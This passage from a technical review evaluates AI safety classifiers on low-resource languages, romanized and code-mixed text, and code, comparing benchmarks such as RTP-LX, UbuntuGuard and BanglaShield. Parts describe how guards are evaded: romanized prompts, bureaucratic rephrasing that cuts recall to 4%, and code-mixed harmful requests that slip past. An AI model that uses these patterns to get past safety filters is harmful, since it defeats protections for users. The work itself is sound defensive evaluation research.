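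The adversarial prompts in RabakBench were chosen from the failures of five classifiers, so those five will score worse on it than on ordinary text. Ranking them against classifiers that weren't used in the selection would be unfair.

### Sets by native speakers

Only native speakers reliably supply the phrasing people use and the harms outsiders don't think of. For AraSafe, 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries contributed 12,000 prompts. For BengaliMoralBench, 30 Bangla speakers wrote 3,000 items on topics such as etiquette during power cuts. Register also matters, since on IndoSafety, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian.

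Building these datasets takes a lot of work. AfriHate, a hate-speech collection in 15 African languages, involved more than 20 institutions. Having native speakers write the data also doesn't guarantee good coverage. About two-thirds of AraSafe's contributors came from Egypt, and AfriHate has fewer than 200 hateful items in some languages, too few to measure recall precisely.

Native sets also have no English counterpart unless someone translates them, so a difference in scores between two languages may come from the items or the labels. Mustafa and Wu describe a shared task on hate speech in which the best system for Bodo, a language of north-eastern India and the least resourced of the four in the task, reached an F1 of 85, while the best for English reached 81. But the Bodo items were easier, and the Bodo annotators agreed with each other far more (0.63, compared with 0.37 for English).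 When annotators disagree as much as the English ones did, some labels are close to arbitrary, and even an excellent classifier will get them wrong.

### What the existing benchmarks leave out

Of the 37 benchmarks in the review, 24 include at least one low-resource language. But only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on such languages, compared with nine of the ten that test general ability. So people know how to collect native text in these languages, although safety researchers have mostly not done so. Indigenous languages of the Americas and the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa are almost absent.

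Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks make no allowance for dialects or mixed language. Seven ignore false positives, and only five measure them systematically. CSRT, one of the five, shows why false positives matter. It tested filters that block any prompt a language model scores as statistically unusual, on the theory that attacks look unusual. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bangla prompts, but might have looked successful on a test with only harmful prompts.

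These counts are approximate. Mustafa scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions, and when Wu rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two gave the same score only 51% of the time. They resolved the disagreements and made the definitions more precise, but a different pair of reviewers might well count 15 or 20 instead of 18.

### English against 30 other languages on RTP-LX

RTP-LX is one of the few datasets with results for many languages and many safety classifiers. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) describes it as about 1,000 prompts, some professionally translated from an English toxicity dataset and others written by hand to be specific to a culture.

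Qwen Team tested its own and other guards on the prompts in 40 languages in 2025. It published separate F1 scores for ten languages and one average for the other 30:

| Guard | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Average of 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 21.1 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1 | 59.8 | 66.7 | 58.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
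| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 92.1 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 74.8 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 43.9 |

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard score almost the same in English, but WildGuard loses 56 points on the 30 other languages, while Qwen3Guard in strict mode loses 8. PolyGuard, which was trained on 17 languages, loses about 13. Multilingual training data is the obvious explanation, although the guards also have different base models. Llama Guard 3 loses only 4 points, but its English score is already low, so the small gap doesn't show that it handles other languages well.

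The last two rows may be the most useful comparison, because they come from the same model. Loose mode, which lets "controversial" items through, lowers Qwen3Guard's score by 17 points in English and 40 in the other languages. The most likely reason is that the model labels many prompts "unsafe" in English but only "controversial" in the other languages. The voice-assistant model showed the same pattern in Javanese. An operator who picks loose mode after testing in English would get a much weaker filter in other languages.

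Scores on RTP-LX from different reports aren't comparable. The Qwen Team gives Qwen3Guard 8B an average of 85.0 and PolyGuard-Qwen 80.9. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two guards 79 and 96, reversing the order and making the gap about four times as large. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen3Guard 90 and PolyGuard-Qwen 87. Different choices of languages or definitions of toxicity could explain these differences. A fair comparison of two guards therefore has to use scores from a single report, preferably one whose publisher sells or maintains neither guard.

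### Polish, with labels by people

Polish is a medium-resource language, with more text and tools than Swahili but little safety data. For *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 900 Polish prompts and answers, with 50 items for each of 14 hazards and 200 safe ones. Models wrote the text, and three experienced annotators checked and corrected the labels Llama Guard proposed. Their agreement on the first 100 items was 0.92 out of 1, so only one annotator checked each remaining item.

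An agreement of 0.92 is unusually high for safety labels. It may be partly because people who start from the same proposed label tend to keep it. That would also give Llama Guard an advantage on the test.

HerBERT, a small Polish language model that the researchers trained on another 6,487 items from the same collection, scored 92.7 on macro-F1, slightly ahead of PolyGuard-Qwen at 92.4. Llama Guard 3 scored 84.0 and WildGuard 76.6. A classifier that always answers "unsafe" scores 43.8.

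HerBERT's result depends heavily on its training and test data sharing an origin. On a Polish translation of WildGuard's test set, the same version of HerBERT scored only 67.8, below Llama Guard's 78.4. Adding about 143,000 translated training items raised HerBERT's score on that test to 82.8. If the researchers had used only their own test set, the small model would have seemed as good as PolyGuard, even though it had mostly learned one collection.

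Krasnodębska and colleagues also translated their Polish test into English, whereas tests are usually translated from English. Llama Guard 3 scored 78.6 on the English version, 5.4 points less than on the Polish one. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, with the plainest instructions, lost 3.9 and 6.8 points. Translation probably damaged some items, since these models are unlikely to understand Polish better than English and nobody checked the English by hand. If translating a test from English into Polish did the same damage, the models would appear weaker in Polish. However, translating WildGuard's test set from English into Polish barely changed Llama Guard's score, which was 78.9 in English and 78.4 in Polish.

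Testers with enough resources should therefore write half the items in each language and translate them into the other. If a classifier does worse on the translated version whichever language it is in, the translation is the cause. If it does worse in Polish even on items first written in Polish, the cause is the language itself.

### Guards from 2026

Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety is a 4-billion-parameter guard model that reads text and images. Singh and colleagues trained it in 12 languages and published results for each. On PolyGuard's translated prompts, its F1 was 84.6 in English and between 78.1 (Thai) and 81.2 (Spanish) in the other 11. Its F1 on answers was 77.2 in English and between 72.8 (Japanese) and 76.7 (Arabic) in the other languages.

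On LinguaSafe, the guard scored 71.9 in Vietnamese and 72.2 in Russian, compared with 71.3 in English. Neither Vietnamese nor Russian was among its 12 training languages, so this is good evidence of transfer, but only to languages with plenty of text. The results don't show how the guard handles Amharic or Igbo. Hindi, where it scored 80.7 for prompts, is the closest tested language, but it has far more data than most low-resource languages.

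*IndicGuard* (2026) covers ten Indian languages, including some with less data. It reports a gap of 1.2 points for prompts and 1.0 for answers between English and the other languages, though on test data from the same project.

For BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues instead had models write the test directly in each language. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from 17 regulations and policy documents in their original languages, and models then generated requests that break or respect each rule. Five language models judged every item, and it stayed in the set only if at least four agreed. Annotators who speak the languages agreed with the final labels 81.6% of the time, so a classifier that matched their judgments perfectly would still be marked wrong on nearly a fifth of the items.

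BabelSafe's 13 language settings include Turkish and Arabic but no truly low-resource language. Its value here is that Zhao and colleagues published recall and the false-positive rate side by side. These are the results for the simplest requests:

| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% | 46% | 48 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 61 |
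| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 71 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94% | 27% | 85 |

The two Llama Guard models have nearly the same F1 score. But the smaller one flags safe and unsafe requests equally often, so its verdicts don't help tell them apart. The larger one misses many unsafe requests but is rarely wrong when it flags a request.

When the same violations were phrased as professional or bureaucratic inquiries, Qwen3Guard's recall fell to 4% and PolyGuard's to 21%. The labels follow national regulations, and a request that breaks one may be acceptable under the guard's own policy, so it would be wrong to attribute the low recall to language. Only gpt-oss-safeguard and Zhao and colleagues' own larger guard received the relevant rule with the request. Gpt-oss-safeguard still caught 72% of the harder requests.

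### African languages and written policies

That mismatch disappears if the guard reads the policy it has to enforce. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests guards this way in ten African languages. It began with questions from 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. One question asks about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm.

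For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules on how an assistant in that country should respond. Two other models then wrote a conversation in which the assistant follows the rules and another in which it breaks at least one. The guard has to tell which is which. Google Translate turned the policies and conversations into the African languages, so UbuntuGuard is an adapted set with local subjects and machine-translated wording.

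Each conversation's label comes from the instructions given to the model that wrote it. If the model was told to break a rule subtly and failed to, the label is wrong. Several general-purpose models score above 98 in English, so this can't have happened often unless they make the same mistakes as the models that wrote the conversations.

Translation is a bigger concern. Abdullahi and colleagues had a language model rate every translation in the test set, and native speakers of Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba each checked 20 examples to find a cut-off. Policies were rated much lower than conversations, averaging 43% compared with 92% in Igbo. Removing everything rated below 70% left 98 of 388 items in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. Tumbuka, also spoken in Malawi, was excluded entirely.

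The table gives F1 for three conditions on the final set:

| Model | Policy and conversation in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
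| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The first three guards have fixed harm categories, and their low English scores show how poorly those categories fit the local rules. PolyGuard seems unaffected by the change of language, but it scores below 67 in all three conditions. A guard that flags everything would score 67 if half the conversations broke a rule, and about half should, given how the researchers made them. Qwen3Guard, which lost only 8 points on RTP-LX, loses between 22 and 33 here.

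DynaGuard, the gpt-oss-safeguard models and the study's seven general-purpose models can all apply a policy they are given. On average, these ten models score 16 points lower when the conversation is translated into an African language, and almost 8 points lower still when the policy is translated too. Translating the policy lowered the scores of eight models but raised those of DynaGuard and the small Qwen model, perhaps because these two cope better when everything is in one language.

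The first figure is rougher than the second because the filter removed many African-language items and the English set does not exactly match those that remained. The filter also kept the best translations, which may be of the simplest texts, so the real loss could be larger. Part of the second loss must come from poor translation of the rules. A policy that a lawyer wrote directly in Igbo might work better than a translated one, but no one has tested this.

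Results for single languages are even less certain. When both texts were in the African language, average error rates were 24% for Swahili, 32% for Zulu, 42% for Luganda and 44% for Nyanja. But there were only 39 Nyanja items, so the interval around 44% extends nearly 16 points either way. Nyanja is clearly harder than Swahili for these models, but it is uncertain whether it is harder than Zulu.

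### Does the language of the policy matter?

Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes a smaller test of this question, with better translations but only in English and Farsi. The researchers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, such as how to receive money from Iran despite sanctions, and checked the Farsi versions by hand. Three chatbots answered all 60 versions, and three guards judged each of the 180 answers twice, once under an English policy and once under the same policy in Farsi. Since the answer stays the same, any change in a guard's verdict comes from the policy's language or from noise.

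Glider, which scores answers from 0 to 4, changed its score by two points or more on 36% to 53% of the answers, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5-nano, which only accepts or rejects answers, changed its verdict on 10% to 21%. FlowJudge, which scores them from 1 to 5, changed its score by two points on at most 3%.

FlowJudge's scores may have been stable only because it rated nearly every answer highly. Its averages were between 4.2 and 5.0, higher than those of the Farsi-speaking researcher who rated the same answers. Glider was too harsh under both policies, but in five of six comparisons its average was closer to the researcher's under the English policy, which suggests that it interpreted the English rules better.

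GPT-5-nano did not clearly perform better with the English policy. It rejected 29 of the 180 answers under the English policy and 20 under the Farsi one, while the researcher would have rejected 7. Its written explanations show one source of error. In one case, a user asked whether to resist a demand by Croatian authorities to unlock a phone, and mentioned buying a new one. GPT-5-nano rejected the chatbot's answer partly for advice on evading the police, apparently because it treated the user's plans as the chatbot's advice.

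The test has no published baseline for how often verdicts change between runs of the same policy. Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, and GPT-5-nano's published rates are averages of three runs. Some of GPT-5-nano's 10% to 21% is therefore noise. Noise would have to be very large to explain Glider's result on its own, but one person's ratings of 30 questions are too little evidence to show which policy language is better.

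Together with UbuntuGuard, this is enough to justify testing the policy in both languages before choosing one, if the guard reads a written policy. The tester should run the test items twice under each version to see how much the results vary when the policy stays the same. If the English version does better, the guard can use it even when every conversation is in Farsi.

### Reading a claim of "supports 100 languages"

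A claim that a classifier "supports" a language may mean only that the base model saw some text in it. The Qwen Team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but its RTP-LX test covered 40, leaving out at least 79. For 30 of those 40, only an average score of 83.9 is available, which could hide a failure. The average would be the same if 29 languages scored 85.4 and one scored 40. Mustafa and Wu found a proportionally wider gap for DuoGuard, whose developers claimed 29 languages but tested four, all high-resource. Nvidia claims only 12 languages for Nemotron 3.5, but a buyer can look up each one.

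The meaning of a test score also depends on who decided what was unsafe. If the test was translated from English and kept its original labels, a good score means that the classifier recognises, in another language, what was labelled harmful in English. If the developers built the test from the same collection as the training data, the classifier may score much lower on other tests, as HerBERT did when it fell from 92.7 to 67.8. Labels by native speakers are more trustworthy, provided the report gives the number of people who labelled each item and how often they agreed.

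Most multilingual results are F1 scores, which don't show how many unsafe prompts a classifier misses or how many safe ones it flags. A reader who knows the share of unsafe items can still narrow down these two error rates with the formula for F1. Suppose half the items are unsafe. An F1 of 37.5, like WildGuard's average on the 30 languages, then means a recall between 23% and 46%, which is poor either way. An F1 of 83.9, like Qwen3Guard's, could mean that the classifier misses 28% of unsafe prompts and flags no safe ones, or that it catches every unsafe prompt but flags 38% of safe ones, which would make a chatbot almost unusable.

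When a test set has almost no safe items, nearly every flag is correct, so F1 makes a classifier look better than it is. Singh and colleagues report that Nemotron 3.5 has an F1 of 72 on XSafety, a benchmark in ten languages, but a recall of only 56%, which is possible only if nearly every flag was correct. For another guard, Granite Guardian 3.3, they list an F1 of 74 and a recall of 38% on XSafety. Even with perfect precision, that recall limits F1 to 55, so at least one of the two figures is wrong unless they cover different prompts.

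## Testing romanized and mixed-language text

Most multilingual benchmarks use each language's official script, such as Devanagari for Hindi. But many people type Hindi in Latin letters, so a classifier can do well on these benchmarks and still fail on much of what its users write.

### How often people type in Latin letters

Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, sorted 3,153 WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal-health charity by language and script. Apart from 321 messages in English, they found:

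| Language | Messages | In Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 860 | 82% |
| Telugu | 523 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 356 | 64% |
| Kannada | 463 | 45% |
| Nepali | 212 | 41% |
| Marathi | 418 | 39% |

A test only in Devanagari would leave out about four-fifths of the charity's Hindi messages. (The paper's text gives 83% for Hindi, but its counts come to 82%.)

The share of romanized messages depends on the service. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a Nepali sexual-health chatbot whose users wrote 61% of their queries in romanized Nepali, 23% in Devanagari and the rest in English. Excluding English, 72% of the queries were romanized, compared with 41% of the Nepali messages to the charity. Operators therefore need to measure the share in their own traffic. Checking a message's alphabet isn't enough, because romanized Hindi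 and English both use Latin letters.

Romanized text is often code-mixed. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues note in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) that people who mix English into Bangla, Hindi, Marathi or Urdu often type everything in Latin letters, while those who mix it into Chinese, Japanese or Korean usually keep the original script.

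Output classifiers can receive mixed-language or mixed-script text even when no user types it. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, asked four models to turn 142 English conversations into romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to other scripts in 17% of its Telugu answers, and Qwen3.5-35B left 16% of its Kannada answers almost entirely in English. GPT-5.5 made such mistakes in only two answers, both in Kannada.

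### How BanglaShield pairs the three forms

Kabir and colleagues built their benchmark from 10,245 Bangla prompts in six published collections, and set aside 2,049 of them for testing. Each prompt exists in three forms:

- **Bangla script** is the original text.
- **Romanized** text comes from a translation model, which had instructions to change only the script.
- **Code-mixed** text starts with a machine translation of the whole prompt into English (60% of prompts), Hindi (25%) or Urdu (15%). A program matches the translated words to the Bangla ones and swaps in about 40% of them. The remaining words stay in Bangla script.

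All three forms of a prompt have the same label, so they can be used in a paired test. But no prompt is both romanized and code-mixed, although people often write Bangla this way, as in "Ami tomorrow office jabo na".

There are four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | no harmful request | 698 |
| Offensive | insulting or discriminatory text that doesn't ask for harmful help | 314 |
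| Harmful | a request for low- or medium-risk help, such as writing misinformation | 538 |
| Severe | a request for high-risk help, for example with weapons | 499 |

The source collections had their own categories. Kabir and colleagues used a fixed rule to assign each category to one of the four labels and did not review the prompts individually.

Their main safety measure is the miss rate. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of prompts with any of the three unsafe labels and $\hat{y}_i$ is the label the classifier gives prompt *i*, with 0 for safe, then

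$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i=0]$$

A severe prompt counts as caught even if the classifier labels it merely offensive. This makes the measure fairly lenient and also allows comparison with guard models that only output "safe" or "unsafe".

### What romanization does to existing classifiers

Kabir and colleagues tested three guard models and six general-purpose models, among them Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model specialised in Bangla:

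| Classifier | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, code-mixed | Missed, romanized | Safe prompts flagged, Bangla script | Safe prompts flagged, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models (average) | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |

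Of these classifiers, PolyGuard and IndicGuard perform best on Bangla script, but their miss rates roughly double when the same prompts are written in Latin letters. PolyGuard's training data contains no Bangla, so its result in Bangla script depends on transfer from other languages. IndicGuard's training data includes Bangla, yet its miss rate rose even more than PolyGuard's.

On romanized text, Llama Guard 3 flagged more prompts overall and was worse at distinguishing safe from unsafe ones. Its miss rate fell by 5.5 points, or about 74 prompts, but it also wrongly flagged about 131 more safe prompts. IndicGuard flagged fewer prompts, with more misses and fewer false alarms, so a lower threshold for romanized text might recover part of its loss. PolyGuard had more misses and more false alarms, which a new threshold wouldn't fix.

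The general models differed widely, which their average doesn't show. Gemma 4 missed 47.4% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 49.1% in romanized form, while Command A+'s miss rate rose from 49.2% to 87.8%. The study has no placebo to measure noise, but noise would change verdicts in both directions. Romanization changed Command A+'s label from right to wrong on 12.7% of the test prompts and from wrong to right on only 0.7%, so noise can't be the main cause. For Gemma 4, the figures are 3.1% and 2.4%, so its changes could all be noise.

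Code-mixing had a much smaller effect, adding two or three points to the average miss rate, though it can still change the verdict on individual prompts. All six general models flagged a request for help disposing of a corpse when it was in Bangla script, but five of them did not flag the code-mixed version.

A classifier's miss matters less if the main model can't understand the request either. Command A+ gave suitable answers to 71% of the offensive prompts in Bangla script but only 25% of the romanized ones, which suggests that it often couldn't read them. With PolyGuard filtering its input, Command A+ complied with 20% of harmful and severe requests in Bangla script and 12% in romanized form. With the same filter, GPT-4.1 mini's compliance rose from 20% in Bangla script to 32% in romanized form, so it could evidently read romanized Bangla. The compliance rates are rough, since the two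 models that judged the answers agreed only 48% of the time on whether an answer complied, and a third model settled the disagreements. Still, the same classifier weakness can do more harm with one model than another, so the classifier and model are worth testing together.

### The classifier trained on BanglaShield

Kabir and colleagues also trained a classifier, also called BanglaShield, with 237 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Gemma's 31 billion. It missed 0.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 1.0% of the code-mixed ones and 0.4% of the romanized ones. Its macro-F1 over the four labels was between 84 and 88, while the best general model for each form of text scored between 42 and 44.

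The low miss rates prove little because 576 of the 698 safe prompts in the test are complaints about online purchases, which the researchers made by inserting customer reviews into ten templates. No unsafe prompt comes from this source. A rule that passed every product complaint and flagged everything else would miss no unsafe prompts in any form and would classify 94% of the test prompts correctly.

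The classifier did learn more than this rule. In Bangla script, it passed all 576 complaints and, judging by its published scores, wrongly flagged about 17 of the other 122 safe prompts. The rule would have flagged all 122. The classifier's false-positive rate on those prompts is therefore about 14%, compared with 2.4% on all the safe prompts. For any service other than a shop's help desk, the 14% rate is the better guide to how often the classifier would block harmless requests, though with so few prompts its 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way.

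The complaints also make the other false-positive rates in the table less reliable. If Llama Guard 3 tends to flag just one or two of the templates when they are written in Latin letters, those templates could account for most of its 131 extra false alarms.

The training data gave the new classifier another advantage. It was trained on 7,172 prompts from the same six collections, labelled by the same rules, while the general models were given only the names of the four labels. Those names don't indicate, for instance, that every mental-health prompt from the XSafety collection counts as harmful. Under these rules, XSafety has no safe prompts. Yet in *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that a few prompts in XSafety and MultiJail are innocuous, and had GPT-4o relabel both sets before using them. On the XSafety prompts in Bangla script, the general models chose the expected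 label 18% of the time on average and the new classifier 92%, but some of the general models' answers that were counted as wrong may be correct.

The classifier was trained and tested on prompts from the same collection, so its performance on a different one is unknown. The Polish classifier HerBERT, also trained and tested on one collection, did much worse on another. BanglaShield's romanized training and test prompts also come from the same transliteration model, so their spelling is probably more consistent than people's.

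Another objection concerns what counts as unsafe. Offensive prompts make up 23% of the unsafe ones, and a guard whose policy allows rude text would be right to pass many of them. Kabir and colleagues themselves expect a chatbot to give these prompts a useful answer. However, their published figures allow a recount with only the harmful and severe prompts:

| Guard | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, romanized |
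|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 31% | 57% |
| IndicGuard | 28% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 52% | 46% |

The pattern is almost unchanged, and PolyGuard and IndicGuard still lose much of their recall on romanized prompts. The pattern holds because each guard judges the same prompts in both forms, so a questionable label affects both results alike. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that romanization weakens these two guards. It doesn't reliably show that the new classifier would miss under 1% of unsafe prompts in use.

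Kabir and colleagues also show that a classifier needs training in both scripts. They trained separate versions of their classifier, each on one form of text. On romanized text, the version trained on romanized prompts had a macro-F1 of 80.2, about twice the 39.4 of the version trained on Bangla script. On Bangla script, the romanized version scored only 44.7. Since the versions share the same sources and labelling rules, the form of the training text must explain the difference.

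### Mixed text can be easier than translated text

Code-switching is another word for code-mixing. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues compared 11 classifiers on English, translated and code-switched versions of two test sets. The table gives F1 scores for five of them:

| Classifier | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, code-switched | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, translated | MultiJail, code-switched (CSRT) |
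|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MD-Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 38.5 | 50.0 |
| Google's moderation service | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 83.1 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| Perspective API | 31.2 | 26.1 | 27.3 | 53.8 | 45.4 | 32.5 |

Kumar and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that code-switching hurts every model. Llama Guard 3 scored the same on code-switched MultiJail as on the English original, and Google's service lost less than a point. More surprisingly, on each dataset, 10 of the 11 classifiers did better on the code-switched version than on the translated one. The exceptions were Google's service on Aegis and Perspective API on MultiJail.

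The way the Aegis set was built probably explains its result. In *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 replace selected words in English prompts with their equivalents in one other language. Most of each sentence stayed in English, so a classifier that handles little else could still process it. MD-Judge's score falls by half on translated text but recovers most of that loss on the mixed-language text. Such a test therefore partly measures how much English remains in the prompts.

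BanglaShield instead starts with Bangla sentences and adds English words to 60% of the prompts. Classifiers still did slightly worse on this set than on pure Bangla. Comparing "code-switched" results across benchmarks therefore requires knowing the base language of the sentences.

CSRT, the code-switched version of MultiJail, combines ten languages in its prompts, and hardly anyone writes like that. *MrGuard* (2025) therefore mixes English with only one other language, which is closer to how people write. Nearly all of CSRT's prompts are also harmful, so a classifier can score well by flagging any text that looks unusual.

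### Why swapping words doesn't produce natural text

One of the safe prompts in BanglaShield is "Bikretar kache kibhabe sohayota chaibo?" (How should I ask the seller for help?). To make the code-mixed version, a program replaced *bikretar* with "seller" but mistakenly replaced *sohayota*, the word for help, with "for". A Bangla speaker would also normally keep the possessive ending and write "seller-er kache". The prompt's label is still correct here, but it would be wrong if the lost word had been "bomb".

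Better word matching would solve only part of the problem. *BERTologiCoMix* (Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury, 2021) points out that word substitution ignores the grammatical rules that restrict where a speaker can switch languages and how the word order changes. Programs can generate mixed sentences that obey these rules, but people use only some of these sentences, depending on social norms and what they want to convey. In 2021 the researchers knew of no method that could pick out the realistic ones.

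Language models now write better mixed-language text than word-swapping programs. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025) summarises research showing that their output largely follows natural patterns, except that it tends to repeat a word in both languages. This repetition could make a safety test too easy, because a classifier has two chances to recognise a drug's name if it appears in both Bangla and English.

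Winata and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mix English with 12 other languages in several ways, then asked native speakers to rate how natural the results seemed, from 1 to 5. Sentences built on English grammar averaged 2.99, and sentences built on the other language's grammar averaged 3.88. The gap was wider in romanized Bangla, where the averages were 3.05 and 4.51. When 11 models answered trivia questions in these forms, they did slightly better on the less natural ones, with an average F1 of 14.9 compared with 14.4. This small difference gives no reason to think that unnatural text makes a test harder.

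Automatic romanization has similar faults. Pant and colleagues romanized Nepali with fixed rules that give each word one spelling, whereas people typing Nepali spell the same word in different ways. The rules also turned "Nepal" into *nepala* and gave the words for "also" and "water" the same spelling, *pani*. A classifier could learn to pass such a test, or fail it, for reasons unrelated to real messages.

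### What a better test would sample

The best source for safe prompts is the service's own traffic, sampled separately for each language and script and labelled by people who read that language and script. These samples would give a realistic false-positive rate, which product complaints can't provide. They would also include text that is both romanized and code-mixed.

Ordinary traffic contains too few unsafe requests to measure recall. To collect more, a tester could show native speakers an unsafe prompt in the official script and ask them to retype it as they would in a chat, with no guidance on spelling or on when to use English. Several people should retype each prompt, because the test also has to cover the variation between their versions. All versions of one prompt count as a single cluster when the tester calculates error bars. The unsafe prompts also need safe counterparts on the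 same subjects, retyped in the same way. Otherwise the test would have BanglaShield's weakness, where the subject alone is almost enough to predict the label.

Khullar and colleagues show the value of testing on both natural and paired text, although their models sorted medical messages by urgency and did not judge safety. On the charity's real messages, the five strongest models scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanized text than on official scripts. The romanized messages might have been harder cases, so the researchers also had GPT-4o translate 453 English medical prompts into both scripts. The average gap on those was 5.4 points. The translated prompts allow the same message to be compared in both scripts, but they lack the natural spelling of the real messages. A similar gap in both sets is therefore stronger evidence that romanization lowers scores than either result alone.

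They also had GPT-4o convert the real romanized messages back into their official scripts. This raised one Qwen model's F1 from 70.5 to 78.0, almost the 78.2 it scored on messages that people had typed in those scripts. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, above the 78.5 it scored on messages typed in the official scripts, so the conversion may also have corrected typing errors. A tester can do the same with unsafe prompts that a classifier misses only in romanized form. If the classifier flags them after conversion, the romanized spelling probably caused the misses.

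Finally, if the classifier writes out its reasoning, the tester can check whether it understood the text. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read another Qwen model's reasoning on the romanized versions of the 453 prompts. Among the cases the Qwen model got wrong, it had understood the message in 92% of those in Hindi but misunderstood it in 69% of those in Telugu. If safety classifiers behave similarly, labelled romanized examples may be enough for Hindi, but a Telugu classifier would first need a base model that can read romanized Telugu.

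## Testing program code

Translating or romanizing a prompt leaves its label unchanged. With program code, a tester first has to decide what the label means, because people call code harmful for at least four reasons:

| What "harmful code" can mean | Mild example | What a labeller needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text inside the code | an insult in a comment | the ordinary policy for prose |
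| Code built to do damage | a program that sends someone's passwords to a stranger | what the program does, and to whom |
| Code with a security flaw | a download page that hands out any file on the server | which flaw it is, and what the fixed version looks like |
| Code that discriminates | a hiring score that deducts points for being married | what the code decides, and which criteria the policy allows |

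### Why code has few telling words

Harmful text is the easiest of the four for an ordinary classifier to detect, because the words that identify it still appear in a comment, a variable name or a string (text that the program stores or displays). *Code domain support*, part of AWS's documentation for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, gives the example of an unfinished Python function with the comment "extract all movies with nudity content", which the filter flags as sexual. But a parental-control program might need this function to hide those films, so the test also needs harmless code with the same words.

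The other kinds give a classifier much less evidence. Code built to do damage, like the ransomware that resembled a backup tool, can use the same commands as ordinary software. A security flaw is often something missing from the code. Suppose a website lets customers download invoices by file name. The safe version checks that the requested file is in the invoice folder, and the flawed version is identical but lacks that check. Discriminatory code usually names the group, but so does code that looks for discrimination. A line that reads a person's age could come from a biased hiring tool, an audit of that tool or a medical program that needs age to estimate the risk of a disease.

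### The policy-grounded Poly-Guard dataset

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers on biased and insecure code. The Poly-Guard dataset's rules come from published policies in eight fields, including finance and law. Its code part has 1,056 items on biased code and 734 on insecure code, and about half of each set is safe. The dataset is unrelated to the multilingual guard model PolyGuard.

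For biased code, a model wrote requests and programs for 12 settings, such as hiring, credit and disease prediction, combined with 17 characteristics, such as age, religion and income. For insecure code, a model wrote functions in C, C++, Python and Java, each with a hidden flaw from one of two standard lists of vulnerabilities. It also described each function precisely enough for another model to write the same code. The descriptions could not contain words such as "insecure", "weak" or "risky".

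The classifiers judged each request alone, then the request together with the answer. Only the second test includes the flawed code. An input classifier that passes the request may be correct, since a user could ask for such a function without knowing that it is unsafe.

The table gives recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) for ten of the classifiers, in percent:

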